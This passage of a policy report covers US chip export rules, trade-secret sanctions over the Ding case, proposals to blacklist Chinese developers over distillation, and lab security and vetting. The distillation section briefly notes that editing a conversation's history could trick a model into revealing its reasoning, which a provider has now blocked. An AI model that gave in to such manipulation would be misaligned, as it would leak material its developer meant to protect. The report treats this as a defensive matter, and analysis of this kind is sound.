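The most specific statements came in November 2026, when The Business Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The six-month figure fits Moonshot's release dates, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If Moonshot is right about its own needs, foreign chips have mattered a great deal to at least one leading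 Chinese developer.

Because a follower's lag grows between releases, slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were just as close to the frontier as before:

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

If Moonshot were two months behind at each release, its lag would average five months if it released a model every six months, and eight months if it released one every year. Intermediate models would reduce both averages. For example, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about three months after it released K3.

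Moonshot's expectation is a worst case. BIS now requires licences for large overseas deployments but has not banned them, and smaller deployments remain outside the rule. Moonshot may also find other chips. It has reasons to exaggerate the damage, perhaps to lobby against the rule or prepare investors for disappointing news, though it also has reasons to reassure customers.

Z.AI's position is less clear. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One person told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. This suggests that both distillation and foreign chips had helped Z.AI. But developers often miss their schedules, and the account comes from one anonymous source. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire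 Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise attributes the pressure on Chinese developers to both the American government and American AI companies.

Rental prices are weak independent evidence that the rule has affected demand. The Business Times reports that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The 7 percent fall might have other causes, and even if it reflects Chinese companies renting less, it doesn't show how well they can manage without the chips.

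### An observation that could separate the two accounts

The best test would compare Chinese companies that lost different amounts of computing power on the same date. The November rule may allow this comparison, because some companies rented many chips abroad before it while others relied more on data centers in China. If controls slow development, the companies that relied most on chips abroad should fall furthest behind during 2027 and 2028, measured on private tests they could not have prepared for. If substitution works, those companies should slow down at first and then recover by using Chinese chips or more efficient methods. A recovery based on smuggled Nvidia chips would not count as substitution, because it would show only that the rule was badly enforced.

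Moonshot's next major release would normally come around January 2027, before the 90-day period for existing services ends. An on-time release would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because Moonshot could have done most of the training beforehand. Models released in the second half of 2027 and later would be better evidence.

The H200 licences allow the same test in reverse. If a lack of chips was holding a company back, a large shipment in 2026 should have sped up its progress compared with similar companies that did not receive one. If scarcity was driving its progress, the company might instead have put less effort into efficient methods and bought less from Huawei. Outsiders would need to know which companies received the chips, when they began using them and how many chips they were already using.

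Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, complicates both comparisons. American companies improved their safeguards against it at about the same time as Washington restricted overseas chips, so a company that relied on both distillation and those chips could slow down for either reason. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that lost most of its overseas chips but had made little use of American models' answers, but no public source identifies such a developer.

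## Sanctions, laboratory security and personnel screening

Export licensing does not stop theft, but the US government can punish foreign companies that benefit from it, laboratories can make it harder, and employers can screen the people with access. In 2026 the US government began imposing sanctions for trade-secret theft. Sanctions require far less proof than a criminal conviction, but there is little sign so far that they deter anyone. Security standards for AI laboratories have concentrated on model weights, which a company can lock away, whereas know-how has to remain accessible to the staff who use it. Screening staff addresses that problem more directly, but it could drive away some of the industry's many foreign-born researchers, who would take their knowledge with them.

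### A sanctions law for trade-secret theft

The U.S. Congress's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report every year on foreign people and companies that have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must have contributed to a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The report must also cover anyone who significantly supported the theft, companies that these people own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

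For each company named in the report, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The options include freezing its property in the United States, putting it on the government's export blacklist, cutting it off from American lenders and investors, and refusing visas to its officers. Foreign individuals named in the report automatically have their American property frozen and lose the right to enter the country. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest but must give Congress the reasons within 15 days. The Act expires in January 2030.

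Under Congress's definition, a company acts "knowingly" if it should have known of the theft, even if it did not. The clause on supporters omits the word, so on a literal reading the government could punish an investor who had no reason to suspect the theft.

The first report under the Act was due in July 2023, but the president did not assign the State Department to prepare it until a year later, according to *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* (Nunnenkamp, Rymland-Kelly and Cinelli, 2024). The Act went unused for three years, until the State Department applied it on 24 February 2026 to a Russian broker of "exploits", tools for breaking into computers through flaws in their software.

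King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them for cryptocurrency and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that openly offers exploits to customers including the Russian government. The State Department sanctioned the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

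A stolen AI training recipe could pass through a broker, as the stolen exploits did. The Act did not require the State Department to show that a Russian agency had ordered the theft or bought the exploits. The Act's Senate sponsors were mainly concerned about China, and eight months later the department used the law in a case involving China.

### The sanctions on Linwei Ding's company and its investor

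On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, the former Google engineer. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them as his start-up Shanghai Zhisuan, the company behind the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three related investment entities. The notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), lists the same five penalties that Operation Zero had received:

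- a freeze on property under American jurisdiction
- a limit of $10 million a year on loans from American banks
- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions under American jurisdiction
- a ban on bank transfers under American jurisdiction
- a ban on significant American investment in the entity's shares or debt

The State Department concluded that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day the Act became law. Ding copied Google's files from May 2022 to May 2023, so the Act covers only the later part of his copying. Nunnenkamp and colleagues had also pointed out that each annual report appears to cover only the previous year's thefts. On that reading, the Act no longer covered Ding's uploads by 2026. The State Department evidently reads the Act differently, perhaps because a company can keep benefiting from a theft for years.

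The department sanctioned MiraclePlus for giving Zhisuan seed money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took any of Google's material. By the time MiraclePlus invested, Ding had founded Zhisuan and copied most or all of the files. Its money therefore supported a company that hoped to use the secrets, which only loosely counts as supporting the theft itself.

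### Two standards of proof

The sanctions came two months after Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. They are consistent with that ruling because he upheld the theft convictions, and the Act does not require that the theft benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

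However, the sanctions are much weaker evidence than a verdict. Ding's lawyers could argue in court that prosecutors had not proved the charges beyond a reasonable doubt, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported, and the judge agreed on seven counts. Zhisuan and MiraclePlus were not defendants at the trial and had no comparable chance to reply before the government sanctioned them. The table also includes the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, which some writers want to use against companies accused of distillation.

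| | Economic espionage conviction | Sanctions under the 2022 Act | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, subject to the judge | The State Department, for the president | A committee of government departments |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | None in the Act | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts |
| State of mind | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit | Thieves and beneficiaries should at least have known of the theft | None |
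| Chance to reply | Trial and appeal | No procedure in the Act | The company can ask for removal afterwards |

In an ordinary trade-secret case, the accused company can argue that the information was not secret or that it worked out the method itself. Rice (2023), in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions*, notes that the 2022 Act gives companies no opportunity to make these arguments. Courts have also held that a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim a constitutional right to due process. Rice wrote before the State Department took over responsibility for the sanctions from the president, a change that may make it easier to sue. In similar sanctions cases, though, judges overturn a decision only if it was arbitrary.

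The government could rely on a jury's finding that Ding stole the secrets, but it may not have such strong evidence in later cases. The Act allows the annual report to include a classified annex, so a company might never see the main evidence against it. A company's place on this list is therefore not proof that it stole anything, and still less proof that a state told it to.

### Whether the sanctions deter theft

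Two uses in one year are too few to measure deterrence. Zhisuan was a young company with little to lose in the United States. Two of the other sanctioned entities are MiraclePlus's renminbi funds, which probably hold few American assets. But the Treasury gave people until 19 January 2027 to wind up their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, so it presumably expected that some people had such dealings. Ding faced much worse consequences in the criminal case.

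The penalties might matter more to investors. A Chinese fund that wants American partners now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, and a founder who promises to replicate Google's systems may have trouble answering. But the government acted almost three years after the FBI searched Ding's home, and few AI methods keep their value that long.

China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

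### Proposals to blacklist companies over distillation

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three phases of sanctions. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to send them American technology, and officials would normally refuse it. This would end the companies' access to H200-class chips, for which officials now consider licences case by case. If distillation continued, the president would use emergency economic powers to bar American cloud companies from renting the three companies computing power for training, and to sanction individual engineers and the resellers behind the false accounts used for distillation. In the last phase, the government would freeze the companies' property and punish foreign firms that kept supplying them.

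The gradual approach is meant to change the companies' behaviour, so each penalty would come with conditions for lifting it. Just Security's article gives the 2022 Act a minor role because it is unsettled whether a model's answers are trade secrets. A company that sells its model's answers to any customer may struggle to persuade a court that they qualify.

The Entity List has a discouraging record. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025. Since then the company has released a series of models that were among the world's best open-weight models. It might have done better without the listing, but the listing clearly did not stop it. Other Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed to carry on the restricted business.

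In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could sanction companies that steal intellectual property. But the Commerce Department had no plan at that time for a listing over distillation, according to Guancha's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026) (roughly, "White House warned that a ban on Chinese models would finish off a hundred Silicon Valley companies"), a Chinese summary of a Politico report. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no such listing had followed by the middle of October.

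The evidence against a particular company may also be open to challenge. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普：別封殺中國開源AI模型* (2026) (roughly, "Nearly 200 American start-ups write to Trump: don't ban Chinese open-source AI models") reports doubts about the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July after a June suspension, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Nathan Lambert, the open-model specialist, and Braden Hancock of the American company Snorkel AI thought two weeks far too short to distil, train and release such a model. This is a good argument against distillation as the main source of K3's abilities, but a weaker one against a smaller contribution, since Moonshot might have queried Fable before the suspension and could have added the answers late in training.

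The US government's other actions since September have mostly concerned chips. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule on overseas data centers, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. The chip-export measures in the annual defense bill are still pending, and Congress does not appear to have passed any law aimed specifically at distillation.

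IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes four bills from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner. One of them, from August, would require a yearly public assessment of China's chips, data centers and models, and of its attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly. This would at least improve the evidence, and it would fill a major gap in the public record if it included an estimate of what those attempts had contributed.

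Blacklisting can also provoke retaliation. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies with alleged military links, China restricted exports to American defence firms and barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. An analyst in PBS's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* expected the effect to be largely symbolic, because most of the firms would not do business in China anyway. Just Security's article calls restrictions on rare-earth metals China's more consequential option, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

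### American start-ups that build on Chinese models

In July, while officials were discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models, a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, sent President Trump a letter from 179 start-ups and other organisations. The signatories included Y Combinator, which funds young companies, and the privacy company Proton. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. They also argued that people elsewhere would keep downloading the models, so only American developers would lose access.

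Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) (roughly, "American technology industry opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, calling them infrastructure") gives several measures of this dependence. Almost half of the start-ups the association surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models. Among American start-ups that used open models and pitched to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the share was 80 percent. Chinese models reached 46 percent of American usage by one count, and Huaqiao's figure from the model marketplace OpenRouter is close to 60 percent.

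None of these groups represents American business as a whole. The association surveyed start-ups with an interest in the issue. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and large companies with direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic hardly appear in its data. The figures still make it credible that a sudden ban would hurt many small companies.

The harm would depend on the kind of penalty. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so it would not by itself stop a start-up from using a model it had already downloaded. According to Just Security's article, the immediate disruption at that stage would be limited. Blocking sanctions would be harder on start-ups, since they would have to stop paying the Chinese developer for access or support. The 2022 Act exempts imported goods, but its definition of goods excludes technical data, so a start-up could not safely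 rely on the exemption for new weights.

Harry Godfrey, the association's director, asked for "a scalpel rather than sledgehammer". Sanctions on the engineers and resellers who ran the false accounts would come closest to that. They would not restrict the published models that American start-ups use, but the companies could probably replace a reseller more easily than a start-up could replace its model.

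### What RAND's security levels protect

Better security could reduce theft without these diplomatic problems. The usual measure is a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024, with each level defined by the strongest attack that a company could probably stop. RAND also roughly estimated the most that each kind of attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacks that the company could probably stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
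|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | $10 million |
| SL5 | The top powers' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND designed its security levels (SLs) to protect model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached SL3, so even an insider like Ding would be hard to stop. He expected companies to need help from their governments' intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. That seems right, because a company cannot find out alone which employees a foreign intelligence service has approached.

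A laboratory can protect weights by keeping few copies, encrypting them, and letting staff use the model without ever seeing the file. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. Suppose that the outgoing connection carries at most 10 megabits a second and the weights take up four terabytes:

time to copy = (4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / 10^7 bits per second = 3.2 million seconds

That transfer would take 37 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Sending a 100-kilobyte document describing the training recipe over the same connection would take less than a tenth of a second.

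Training recipes are harder to protect than model weights, mainly because staff can use weights without reading them but can't improve a recipe without knowing what is in it. Engineers discuss recipes in meetings, chat messages and code reviews, any of which could leak. Ding evaded Google's document tracking by pasting text into a notes application. A more patient insider could have read the documents and written them down from memory at home.

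### Where the laboratories stand

Belfield's statement is more than two years old, and laboratories have spent heavily on security since. They publish too little for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale today. When Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and said it was not yet trying to withstand the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. No leading laboratory appears to have claimed publicly since then that it could defeat a determined operation by a major intelligence service. Companies have good reason to say little, because a precise account of their defences would help an attacker.

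*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, reported in 2026 that governments, laboratories and other companies had yet to adopt systematic security practices for AI. Two of its ten most important priorities are hardware protections, one that encrypts weights, code and data while a chip is using them and another that provides a tamper-proof module for weights. These would help against hackers and dishonest technicians, but they would not stop a researcher from telling a friend at another company the result of an experiment.

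### Catching distillation without punishing customers

Distillation requires separate defences, because the data leaves through the service the laboratory sells. Anthropic looks for patterns in customers' queries that suggest bulk collection, and it has tightened identity checks for the kinds of account fraudsters used most. Zhou reports that in October it also stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Since operators quickly replace banned accounts, bans mainly raise their costs. The best sign so far that the measures work is an anonymous source's claim that better safeguards contributed to the delay of Z.AI's next model.

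The price is that honest customers come under suspicion. A university that tests models, a company that grades thousands of essays and a software firm that generates practice problems may all send long runs of similar queries. Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags only one honest account in a thousand would produce these results:

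| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 25,000 | 22,500 |
| Honest customers | 9,975,000 | 9,975 |

Almost a third of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Resellers' mixed pools of accounts make such mistakes more likely. If the provider suspends flagged accounts automatically, thousands of people could lose a service their business depends on. If it reviews each case by hand, the distillers keep collecting answers while it does so. A provider could slow down suspicious accounts before suspending them and give customers a quick way to appeal.

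Mistakes become more serious when providers share lists of suspects with each other or with the government. A wrongly suspected customer could then lose access to every leading American model at once, perhaps without learning which company made the accusation.

### Vetting staff and dividing up secrets

Since employees carry some of a laboratory's know-how in their heads, the laboratory has to decide whom to trust with it. Many employers already check criminal records and references. A stricter scheme might also cover debts, outside jobs and contacts with foreign officials, and repeat the checks every few years. The government could go further and issue something like a security clearance, using intelligence files that companies cannot see. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees wanted vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but such vetting was not on their list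 of top ten priorities.

The record of vetting is mixed. Klaus Fuchs passed British security checks before he went to Los Alamos, and Ted Hall, who also spied for the Soviet Union there, was born in New York. Peter Williams held a senior post at a defence contractor and had presumably passed checks before he sold its exploits. These are famous failures, and nobody can count the spies whom vetting kept out, but they show that a check at hiring is not enough. Google could have enforced a ban on secretly working for another company, which would have caught Ding earlier than any inquiry into his loyalty.

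Screening for spies produces many false alarms because spies are rare. If five people in a staff of 5,000 worked for a foreign intelligence service, a screening process that caught four of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else would put about 100 innocent people under suspicion.

Compartments limit the damage without judging anyone's character. Each employee learns only what the job requires. If each person who knows a secret has the same small chance q of leaking it in a year, and n people know it, then

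chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a secret independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent when 500 people know it and 5 percent when 50 do. In practice some employees are more likely to leak than others, but telling fewer people reduces the risk even when the employer can't identify who they are.

Compartments slow research. An engineer who cannot see another team's failed experiments may repeat them, and small changes in one part of a training recipe can upset another part. Stolen methods would save a close follower just under three months, if efficiency triples each year and the thief gets everything. A leader that works 5 percent more slowly because of compartments loses about 0.6 months of progress a year, so they protect its lead only if they prevent at least one complete theft about every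 five years. If they slow research by a quarter, they would have to prevent one every year. Most thefts are partial, so the tolerable slowdown is probably small. It makes sense to reserve compartments for the few results that were most expensive to find.

### Foreign researchers and the June hearing

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment later found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Both studies cover researchers who publish, so they may not exactly describe the staff of a secretive laboratory, and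 many of these researchers may since have become American citizens.

A scheme modelled on American security clearances would exclude many researchers with Chinese degrees, because such clearances normally require citizenship. If it drove away only a tenth of them, American institutions would lose nearly 4 percent of their top researchers. Some would probably take their experience to Chinese laboratories. In an earlier case, the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, in 1950 over alleged communist ties. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

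Witnesses disagreed about these risks at the House China committee's hearing on economic espionage on 25 June 2026. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, Magnier reported. John Yang, the head of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, wanted "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", a comparison Godfrey used for sanctions a month later. Yang and several others accepted that China's spying needed a response but argued that targeting students and researchers of Chinese descent would itself weaken American security.

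Shedd's description of the methods fits the cases intelligence agencies have made public, but it gives no reason to treat ancestry as evidence. The China Initiative failed largely because it treated links to China as evidence. Even if every spy in a laboratory had been born in China, the great majority of its Chinese-born staff would still be innocent. Investigators who watched only Chinese-born staff would also miss people like Hall and Williams. Profiling could also make Chinese-born employees reluctant to report an approach from a foreign agent, for fear of becoming suspects.

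American law limits such profiling. Employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, or by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from non-citizens as part of its export-control checks. A laboratory can avoid most of this legal risk by applying the same checks to everyone who can see the most valuable training results, wherever they were born. Even identical checks would burden some people more than others, because an engineer from Shanghai may need several interviews to answer a question about relatives abroad that an engineer from Ohio can answer in a minute.
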